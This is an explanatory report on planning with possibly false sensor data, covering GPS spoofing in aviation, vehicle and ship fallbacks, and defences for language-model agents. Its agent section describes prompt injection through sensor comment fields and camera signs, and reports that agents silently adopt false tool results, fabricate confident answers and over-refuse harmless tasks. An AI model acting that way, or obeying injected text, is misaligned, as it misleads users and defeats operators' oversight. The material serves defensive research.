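Checks can also deter attacks. An adversary who faces the 90% check on every flight succeeds one time in ten. An attack is then not worth attempting if it costs more than a tenth of what success would bring, so cheap attacks are harder to deter.

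An adversary may want the vehicle to turn back or stop. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis, which then stayed still as a precaution. If an adversary can trigger 1,000 false alarms and each one sends a drone home at a cost of 100, the total damage equals ten lost drones, even though none has crashed. The trials with a compromised lidar showed that a vehicle can also make an emergency stop when its lidar stops sending data. This is a reason to have a degraded mode in which the vehicle can still do part of its job.

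### Expected cost or worst case

Unlike a planner that minimises expected cost, one that follows a worst-case rule doesn't need a probability, because it chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The drone's worst outcome costs 10,000 if it carries on, 10,020 if it checks first (because the check can miss the false position), and 100 if it turns back. Under this rule, the drone would turn back even if the chance of spoofing were one in a million, so a drone that followed it on every flight would deliver nothing.

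Minimising expected cost is easiest to justify when an operator makes thousands of similar flights, has measured how often things go wrong and can replace what it loses. Losses then average out, and excessive caution is an ordinary business expense. A worst-case rule makes most sense when nobody has good data on the adversary or when a single failure would kill people. A low average loss does not protect the people on a flight that crashes, and an intelligent adversary tends to push events towards the worst outcome.

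A worst-case rule depends on which outcomes the designer lists. If turning back can also end in a crash, all three choices have about the same worst outcome, and the rule no longer helps choose between them.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989) provides the theory for an intermediate rule. The planner finds each action's worst expected result across a range of probabilities, then chooses the action for which that result is best. If the chance of spoofing is between 0.1% and 5%, the highest expected losses are 500 for carrying on, 74.5 for checking and 100 for turning back, so the drone checks. If the range extends to 10%, the figure for checking rises to 129, so the drone turns back. This seems the most sensible of the three rules against an adversary, but the choice depends heavily on the upper end of the range, which somebody has to justify.

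### What airline crews do

Airlines encounter interference with satellite navigation daily and have well-developed procedures for it. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, last revised in July, is the main European guidance. It recommends, but doesn't require, that crews near affected areas verify their position by other means, compare satellite time with other clocks and be ready to switch to conventional procedures. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide gives similar advice and emphasises landing approaches that use ground-based equipment.

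Much of the EASA advice is about preparation. Before flying into an affected area, an airline should make sure that its backup systems work without satellite navigation. It should also carry enough fuel for longer approaches and holding.

Systems can depend on a suspect data source in ways that are easy to miss. OPSGROUP warns in its crew guidance that disconnecting GPS from the flight management computer doesn't protect the terrain warning system or the weather radar. The computer may also have trouble selecting ground beacons automatically, because it uses GPS to check where they are. Some inertial systems can automatically take their starting position from GPS, which would corrupt the backup before the flight begins.

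A safety system can become dangerous when it uses false data. An aircraft's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a false position can trigger an instruction to pull up when there is no terrain in the way. EASA reports that some crews responded to false warnings with rapid climbs that they hadn't coordinated with air traffic control. The instruction to pull up also takes priority over warnings about other aircraft, so a crew following a false instruction could climb towards another aircraft.

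OPSGROUP recommends that crews switch off the map-based warnings at cruising altitude if their airline's procedures allow it. Aircraft at that height are normally well clear of terrain, so crews give up little protection. Near the ground, crews should still obey the basic warnings immediately, because those use a radio altimeter, which satellite spoofing doesn't affect. The right response to a terrain warning therefore depends on its source and the aircraft's height.

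Finnair's experience shows that distrusting GPS data disrupts a flight less when the crew has a fallback. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that interference disrupted on approach to Kuopio, Finland, in November 2026. The aircraft climbed again, then approached a different runway from another direction and landed on time. The Barents Observer's *Finnair Captain* reports that spoofing disrupted a first approach at Kirkenes, Norway, in April of that year, and that the second succeeded. In the same article, Finnair's chief flight instructor said that crews can switch off GPS entirely if necessary and that every flight has an alternate airport.

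Joensuu, also in Finland, had only satellite guidance for landing. Crews may not start or continue an approach there during interference, and the aircraft had to return to Helsinki, according to Eye on the Arctic's *GPS interference prevented Finnair’s airplane from landing in Joensuu*. This is a worst-case rule because it applies however likely the position is to be correct. Finnair doesn't apply it to the rest of the flight. Its aircraft use several sources and can navigate accurately for hours without GPS, the airline explained in ERR News' *Finnair plane aborts landing at Tartu airport due to GPS interference*. An error of a kilometre is usually tolerable at cruising altitude but could be fatal just before landing.

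Tartu in Estonia had the same weakness as Joensuu. Reuters' *Finnair pauses some Estonia flights due to GPS interference* (2024) reports that after interference forced two flights to turn back in one week, Finnair suspended the route for about a month so that the airport could introduce an approach without GPS. Permanent equipment is expensive. All Things Nordic's *Norway Invests in Satellite-Independent Airport Navigation as Arctic Aviation Faces New Risks* (2026) reports that Norway's government has proposed up to 125 million kroner for a conventional landing system at the new Mo i Rana airport. Such systems make a good backup because interference with satellite signals doesn't affect them, but their radio signals are also unauthenticated, so an adversary could attack them separately.

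Four people died when an air ambulance crashed near Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. According to the US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* notes that the investigators' preliminary report doesn't establish how far the jamming contributed to the accident.

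### Minimal risk conditions for automated vehicles

For road vehicles, the standard term for a safe fallback is a minimal risk condition. SAE's driving automation standard, J3016 (2021), defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A vehicle with conditional automation needs a person ready to take over, while at higher levels of automation the vehicle has to reach the condition by itself.

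Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping at once. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 25 metres per second, a car that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at that limit travels 250 metres before braking and another 78 while braking, so it needs data reliable enough to keep it in its lane for 328 metres.

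Ten seconds isn't always enough for a person to take back control from an automated vehicle. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at about 113 km/h when nothing urgent was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the slowest driver's car would have covered about 800 metres in that time. The driver also needs time to understand the situation, and the displays may show the same false position that the planner used.

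Remote operators can also be overwhelmed when many vehicles ask for help at once. Waymo says its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Some cars asked for confirmation first, and the backlog of requests left cars waiting in the road and added to congestion. The power cut was not an attack, but a false signal that affected a whole district could cause the same surge in requests. A fleet that relies on human help therefore needs enough operators for peak demand, or a fallback that doesn't require them.

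A planner also relies on sensor data to choose a fallback, such as stopping or pulling over, so false data can lead it to choose the wrong one. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling out of traffic is normally safer than blocking a lane, but here the robotaxi should have stayed where it was.

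### Ships

Ships can't rely on stopping either. A loaded tanker may need several kilometres to stop, and once it has stopped, wind and current can carry it onto rocks.

The international collision regulations contain rules for doubtful data. They require a lookout by all available means, prohibit assumptions based on "scanty information", and require a ship to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. If there is any doubt about the risk of collision, the crew must assume that the risk exists. This rule assumes the worst case, but the response, a change of course or speed, normally delays the ship by only a few minutes.

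The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. It scheduled a voluntary version for adoption in May 2026 and plans for binding rules to take effect in 2032. Drafts of the code require designers to define the conditions in which a ship may operate autonomously, and fallback states for when it can't stay within those conditions. The best fallback state may change during the voyage. Holding position could suit a ship in open water, but in a narrow channel, anchoring or continuing slowly under remote control may be safer.

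### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance lets an engineer use a complicated planner without proving that it is always safe. Sha described the basic arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A monitor watches the system while the complicated controller runs it. If the system approaches a dangerous state, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified.

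The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the danger. If a drone is flying at speed *v* towards a boundary it must not cross, the switch has to happen before the remaining distance falls to

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*,

where *t* is the time the switch takes, *a* the braking rate and *e* the largest expected position error. At 10 metres per second, with a switch time of 0.2 seconds, braking at 5 m/s² and an error of 3 metres, *d* is 15 metres.

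Desai, Ghosh and colleagues tested a system of this kind in *SOTER* (2019). In 104 hours of simulation, drones flew about 1,500 km around a city. The simple controllers took over and prevented a potential failure 109 times, while the complicated ones remained in control more than 96% of the time. The drones also crashed 34 times, each time because the computer didn't run the simple controller soon enough after the monitor triggered the switch. The proofs about the controllers had assumed that they would run on time. The team attributed the delays to its ordinary operating system and expected a real-time one to prevent them.

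The simulations tested unreliable software, not false sensor data. If spoofing shifts the drone's position by 50 metres, the 3-metre allowance for error is too small, and the monitor may switch to the simple controller only after the drone has crossed the boundary. The simple controller may also steer by the false position, even if it works correctly. Both need a position source that the same attack can't reach. The aircraft terrain warnings fail because they lack one.

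ISD-SLAM, a lidar defence, falls back on motion sensors, but these stay accurate enough for only a few seconds. A fallback therefore needs a stated duration as well as a detection rate, and the planner should use that time to reach a condition in which it no longer needs the missing data.

The planner also needs some indication that it is in a degraded mode. GPS World's *Signal authentication is not navigation integrity* argues that a receiver should pass on the age of its last successful authentication, its current uncertainty and the reason for any downgrade, and that it should sometimes withhold its position. Withholding a position helps only if other software doesn't silently substitute the last valid one.

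### When to trust a source again

A planner can stop using a suspect source immediately, but it should be slower to start using that source again. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), which reproduces the introduction to the FAA's guide, notes that the effects of spoofing can persist after the false signals end. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

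OPSGROUP advises crews to first make sure that the spoofing is over, for example by waiting for 10 minutes of normal readings. The time and date should be right, the ground speed should fit the airspeed, and position and altitude should be consistent. Even then, the receiver may have stored false data that causes a failure later in the flight. In most cases only a hard reset guarantees that the receiver is sound, and the reset may have to wait until the aircraft is on the ground.

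Normal readings are weak evidence when a contaminated receiver can produce them too. Suppose that spoofing contaminates 20% of receivers and that half of those look normal for the next 10 minutes. Among the receivers that look normal, the contaminated share is

0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

An 11% chance of a bad receiver may be acceptable in cruise when other sources are available, but it is much too high for a landing that depends on GPS. OPSGROUP therefore lets crews reconnect GPS to the flight computer after leaving the area but advises them to avoid satellite-based approaches unless they are certain everything is working normally.

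If the waiting period is fixed, an adversary who knows it can also stop for ten minutes and start again. Agreement with an independent source is better evidence that the data can be trusted than a period without signs of attack. An automated vehicle should restore its clock first, since authentication depends on it, then the receiver's stored satellite data, and then the position. The planner must also discard anything it calculated from the false data, such as corrections to its inertial sensors or new entries in its map. Otherwise, a healthy receiver may seem to disagree with the vehicle's other data, and the planner may reject the receiver's correct data.

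People also have to regain trust in their systems after interference. The FAA's guide lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference on pilots. A crew that has heard several false terrain warnings may hesitate when a real one sounds. OPSGROUP asks crews to discuss, before the approach, which warnings could be false and which they must always obey.

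### What to record for investigators

After a flight with spoofing, OPSGROUP asks crews to file a safety report and record the event in the aircraft's technical log, so that engineers know to reset the receiver. Data on unusual effects should go to the equipment's manufacturer. In its online guidance, EASA (2026) asks for reports of all spoofing, including shifted maps and clocks, and of receivers that don't recover within a reasonable time. Airlines may leave out jamming that didn't affect safety, because these reports have become a burden and add little to the data already collected automatically. As airlines adopt this guidance, counts of voluntary jamming reports will become even less complete.

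UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated vehicle to keep a time-stamped record of events such as a request for the driver to take over or the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre. An investigator can use this record to establish what the vehicle did, but not whether it had good reason to. That would also require the sensor data from before and after any alarm about the data, the result and age of each check, the source the planner switched to and the time it restored trust in the original source. Records of false alarms are just as useful, because they show how much disruption unnecessary caution causes.

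The log should start well before the alarm, since spoofing may begin long before anyone detects it. Linking and signing the entries makes deletions detectable but doesn't reveal a false timestamp, so a vehicle that sets its clock from satellite time should also number its entries or record the time from a second clock. OPSGROUP advises airline crews to take a similar but simpler precaution by setting a mechanical watch before departure and noting its time when spoofing begins.

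## AI agents built on language models that read sensor data

A language model gets sensor readings through ordinary software, which fetches them and puts them in the model's context, the text and images that the model works from. An agent is a language model with tools, which are programs it can call to fetch data or to act, for example by opening a valve. *Agentic IoT* (2026), a survey of agents that work with connected devices, describes a system that gets sensor readings and weather data through tool calls and uses them to make irrigation decisions.

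### How a reading loses its provenance

Suppose a soil probe signs a message containing its name, the time, a sequence number and a moisture reading of 12%. The farm's server checks the signature and stores the message. When the agent queries a tool about the field, the tool returns a short line of text giving the moisture as 12%. This text omits the probe's name, the age of the reading and the result of the signature check, unless the tool's developer chose to include them. Passing on the whole signed message wouldn't help much, because a language model can't reliably verify a signature by generating text and would have to call another program to do it.

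Images lose their provenance in a similar way. Software usually shrinks or crops a camera frame before a model receives it, which invalidates the signature and removes any C2PA manifest. If another model summarises a day of readings, the summary is new text that no sensor signed.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that language models combine trusted and untrusted material into a single stream of tokens, the small pieces of text they process. If a tool writes "verified" beside a reading, the model receives that word as more text, and anyone who can edit the record can add it too.

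### Injected instructions and false readings

In prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in data that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. False data can also mislead an agent without containing any instructions, because correct reasoning from a wrong number can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The two failures can have the same result but need different defences.

In a hypothetical example, an agent waters a field when soil moisture falls below 20%. The true moisture is 12% and drops by 1.5 percentage points a day, so without water the crop will start to wilt in two days, when moisture reaches 9%. An adversary who wants to stop the watering could put an instruction to cancel it in the sensor record's comment field, and an agent that obeyed would be following the adversary instead of the farmer.

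The adversary could also change the reading from 12% to 35%. The agent would then calculate that the field needs no water for

(35 − 20)/1.5 = 10 days,

although the crop will start to wilt in

(12 − 9)/1.5 = 2 days.

A filter that removes every instruction from the data would stop the injected command but leave the false 35% moisture reading in place. Training the model to obey only the farmer wouldn't fix this either, because the farmer wants it to act on moisture readings. A warehouse agent has the same problem if a shelf sensor reports 400 boxes when only four are left.

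| Defence | Instruction in the comment field | False moisture reading |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for instructions | Stops it if the filter recognises it | No effect |
| Planning before the model reads any data | Stops it | No effect |
| Signature made by the probe | Exposes it if someone added it after signing | Exposes a change made after signing, but not water poured on the probe |
| Comparison with an independent probe | No effect | Exposes it if the other probe is correct |

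*Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026), a study of intrusion detection on farms, considers an attacker who alters moisture readings on the network. The dataset it examines has only 1,229 records of this kind of attack, so detectors trained on it have few examples to learn from.

Checks for harmful language are also a poor defence against false readings. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no explicitly harmful wording can still cause a dangerous physical action. For example, an instruction to leave a valve closed sounds harmless to anyone who does not know that the field is dry.

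### Misleading text in a camera scene

Models that interpret images can also read words in them, so a sign in front of a camera can act as a prompt injection. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on four systems that use such models to make decisions. The adversary could show a sign to the camera but couldn't touch the vehicle or break into its software.

The attacks' highest success rates were 72.8% for a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing, 81.8% for the driving system DriveLM and 95.5% for CloudTrack, which identifies objects from the air. On a real robotic vehicle, the best result was at least 87%. These figures measure effects on the model's decisions, not crashes. The signs also worked in scenes the team hadn't used to design them. Some signs failed, including in two examples where DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, correctly decided to stop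 for pedestrians.

The systems failed because their models treated words in the scene as commands. But a vehicle can't ignore all text, because it has to obey genuine diversion signs. A signature from the camera wouldn't help, since the attacker's sign really was in the scene. Burbano and colleagues call for work on filters, better training and defences with provable guarantees.

### What agents do with false tool results

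Experiments with faulty tools are the closest available evidence on how agents treat false readings. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks, including vehicle control, file handling and travel booking. In some trials a tool returned an explicit error, and in others it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%.

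The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool worked correctly, so 58.8% overstates how well they could tell a wrong value from a correct one. Some of the wrong values were impossible, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. In the irrigation example, however, changing a moisture reading of 12% by 20% to 60% would give a value between about 5% and 19%, which could be real.

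More reasoning didn't make the agents better at noticing problems. The reasoning version of each model treated results as problems less often than its ordinary counterpart, by 9.3 percentage points overall, but changed its next action more often. The two versions recovered about equally well. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every tool result, but this had no measurable effect. The study tested few models, and an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it in writing counted as having missed it.

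Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how often false results reached the final answer. They altered the output of three tools and tested 14 models:

| Tool | Agent adopted the false result | Agent adopted it on questions it could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
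| Program that runs calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Larger errors were easier to reject, but agents still adopted about a quarter of the calculation results that the team had changed by more than a factor of two. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the plausible false results.

Agents adopted false search results more often for facts that change quickly. This suggests that they may also accept false sensor readings, because a model can't have memorised this morning's soil moisture. The comparison is imperfect, since a sensor agent may have past readings or a weather forecast to check the new value against.

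When agents adopted a false search result or calculation, only 4.2% of their final answers contained a warning to the user. Yet when two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs. A log of an agent's reasoning may therefore mention a conflict even when the farmer receives a confident recommendation.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that problems begin when an agent first accepts faulty data, before it retries or loses track of its goal. Between 6% and 26% of the runs with faults ended in a confident, invented answer. A second model that checked the tools' structured output reduced this share.

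### Checks outside the model

An agent may report a suspect value even after a warning, so some developers give the final decision to ordinary code. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this approach with a system called SilentGuard. It runs in the harness, the code that carries out the agent's tool calls.

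SilentGuard uses relationships that must hold if the tool works properly. Suppose a warehouse has 400 pallets and the agent asks how many are refrigerated. The harness sends extra queries and checks that

refrigerated + not refrigerated = all pallets.

If the tool ignores the condition, it returns 400 for each group. The counts sum to 800, so the check fails. The harness repeats the original query once and, if the check fails again, withholds the number from the agent.

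In the main test, seven openly available models answered questions about a catalogue of 400 records using a tool that returned wrong counts. The table compares ways of handling the wrong counts.

| Method | Wrong answers when the tool was faulty | Correct answers when it worked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warning from the harness | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
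| SilentGuard withholds the number | 1.7% | 84.9% |

SilentGuard's error rate is low mostly because its agents often give no answer. With faulty tools, they said in 95.8% of runs that they couldn't determine the count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of all tasks involved a fault, the agents would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without a check, they would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong.

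Dip and colleagues also tested three versions of GPT-5.6. SilentGuard's check was much more useful when run in the harness than when the models had to run it themselves. In the harness, it reduced the models' wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. When the models ran it, they also gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy with working tools fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

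SilentGuard would miss false readings from a stock sensor if the numbers still added up. On six new kinds of fault, some of which its checks couldn't detect, 24.5% of the answers were still wrong. Sensor data needs rules based on the physical process. For example, code could flag a rise in soil moisture from 12% to 35% in an hour if there had been no rain and the valve was closed. A false value within the normal range and rate of change would still pass.

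Code can also check the action the agent proposes. Feng and colleagues recommend testing plans against physical limits as well as checking their meaning. A daily limit on water would prevent the agent from flooding the field but not from letting it dry out, so the code also needs a rule for inaction, such as asking the farmer before the field goes more than three days without water.

### Labels that travel with the data

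Another approach is to keep a label on each value and restrict what the value can affect. This is called information-flow control. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which every value is either trusted or untrusted, and a value calculated from several others is trusted only if all of them are:

trusted + untrusted → untrusted.

If an agent combines a trusted weather forecast with a reading from an unsigned probe, the resulting irrigation estimate is untrusted. A rule might allow the agent to message the farmer based on that estimate but not to open a valve.

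The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses one model to turn the user's request into a short program before the system fetches any untrusted data, and another to extract information from that data without being able to call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks whether the rules allow the call to use those values.

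To irrigate the field, the planning model might write a program that opens the valve if the moisture reading is below 20%. An instruction in the comment field can't add a new step, because the model wrote the program beforehand and never reads the comment. But if the moisture reading is a false 35%, the program will still run as written and leave the valve closed.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, use the term "branch steering" for attacks in which false data determines which of a plan's existing branches an agent follows. They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. They also tested two defences and designed an attack against each to show its limits. One defence compares the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, and the other uses a second model to confirm what the first one found.

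Rules on data could prevent some false readings from changing which branch a program takes, but CaMeL checks these rules only before tool calls. If a false reading leads an irrigation agent to leave a valve closed, the agent makes no tool call, so CaMeL has nothing to check. The program would need to make skipping the watering an explicit tool call, with a rule that allows it only when the reading is trusted.

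Labels can also become too broad to be useful. If a model summarises readings from 20 probes and one of them is unsigned, the whole summary becomes untrusted, because nobody can reliably determine which readings influenced which words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced the FIDES system, mentions a less restrictive method that finds the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those alone. A simpler solution for numbers is to have ordinary code average the 19 signed readings and leave out the unsigned one, so the result stays trusted.

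### Passing data from one agent to another

Provenance can be lost again when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). One agent treated a database record as untrusted, but the coordinating agent copied the record's contents into a message to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole message as instructions from its user and followed a command hidden in the record.

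The team's solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the data's labels. They tested it on a benchmark with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. However, the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and in tests where adversaries adapted their attacks, they succeeded against every leading model examined.

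### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in a standard single-agent benchmark while agents completed a comparable share of tasks. Later tests on harder tasks found greater drawbacks.

| Defence | Tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent | Professional tasks shared among several agents | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed on average, 13.4 for the two strongest models |
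| Multi-CaMeL | The same | A further 3.2 points on average, 0.85 for the two strongest |
| CaMeL for computer use | Operating desktop and web applications | Leading models kept at most 57% of their performance |
| SilentGuard | Counting catalogue records | No loss with working tools, but usually no answer with faulty ones |

The two strongest models in the multi-agent tests were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that the performance loss tends to shrink as models improve, although not steadily. The loss is larger for computer use because the planning model can't see the screen and has to prepare for many situations. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in the earlier benchmark. Some smaller models did better with this structured planning than without it.

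Both teams switched off CaMeL's rules on data values, so their figures cover only the performance lost by separating planning from data. Requiring signed moisture readings would increase that loss, depending on how often genuine readings arrived without valid signatures. The rule could be unworkable on a farm with many old probes that don't sign their readings.

### How models use source labels

A simpler option is to tell the model where each piece of data came from and let it decide what to trust. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested this on 450 tasks in which the correct action was clear. They added a statement, labelled trusted or untrusted, that pointed to a different action. The model's instructions specified which sources it could rely on.

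Five openly available models chose the wrong action 6.7% of the time without the added statement, 9.5% when it was labelled untrusted and 12.2% when it was labelled trusted. The statement caused fewer errors when labelled untrusted, but the models didn't fully ignore a source they had been told not to use. Without the instructions about sources, the error rate for untrusted statements was 14.9%.

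Yang and colleagues found an even smaller effect when they labelled false web search results. Six models adopted 75.4% of the false results without a label, 74.9% with a "high reliability" label and 70.3% with a "low reliability" label. A score of 0.10, meant to indicate very low reliability, reduced adoption only to 71.5%. Naming Reuters rather than the social network X as the source on the label also made little difference.

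How information reaches a model may matter more than how it is labeled. Six models adopted a false calculation 40.2% of the time when it came from a tool call, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in which tools the models could use, so the source may not explain the whole gap. The difference was small for web searches.

Models can also mistake repetition for independent evidence. *LaunderBench* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that calls a date widely documented because many pages repeat it, although they all trace back to one anonymous forum post. A farm agent could make the same mistake if a dashboard, a daily report and a supplier's data feed all repeated the reading from one probe.

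Prompts that encourage caution had mixed results. Yang and colleagues told models to make more tool calls when results conflicted. The models then adopted false calculations 30.4% of the time, down from 40.2%, with no loss of accuracy, but they still adopted false search results 70.0% of the time, down from 75.4%. Telling models to compare results with their own knowledge worked better for searches but made the models less accurate when the search results were correct.

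Agents can also be too cautious. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The benchmark was designed around prompt injection, so the model may have detected signs of a security test and may refuse less often in ordinary work. A farmer whose agent refused half of its ordinary jobs would probably switch it off or remove its safeguards.

These experiments measured warnings, refusals and missing answers, but not how often an agent asks a person to confirm a doubtful reading before acting. Asking makes sense when the farmer is available and the crop can tolerate a delay. The expected-cost rule can help decide when asking is worth the delay, but code has to apply the rule if the model tends to act on readings it has identified as doubtful.

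### No direct test with signed sensor data

No published experiment appears to have given a language-model agent sensor readings with valid, invalid and missing signatures and measured how its actions changed. Liao and colleagues used written labels in place of a real provenance system, and Yang and colleagues tested reliability labels only on web searches. So we don't yet know whether an agent would respond sensibly to a note saying that a moisture reading has a valid signature and is 40 seconds old.

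A useful experiment would have to include false readings with valid signatures, such as those from a probe that somebody has watered. An agent that gave more weight to signed data would do better when someone altered a reading on the network, but might do worse when someone had watered the probe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same distinction for signed documents and code, and advises that authentication should never automatically make something trusted. Until someone runs such tests, developers have little reason to leave signature checks to the model. Ordinary code can check the signature and age of each reading, and decide which actions the reading may trigger.
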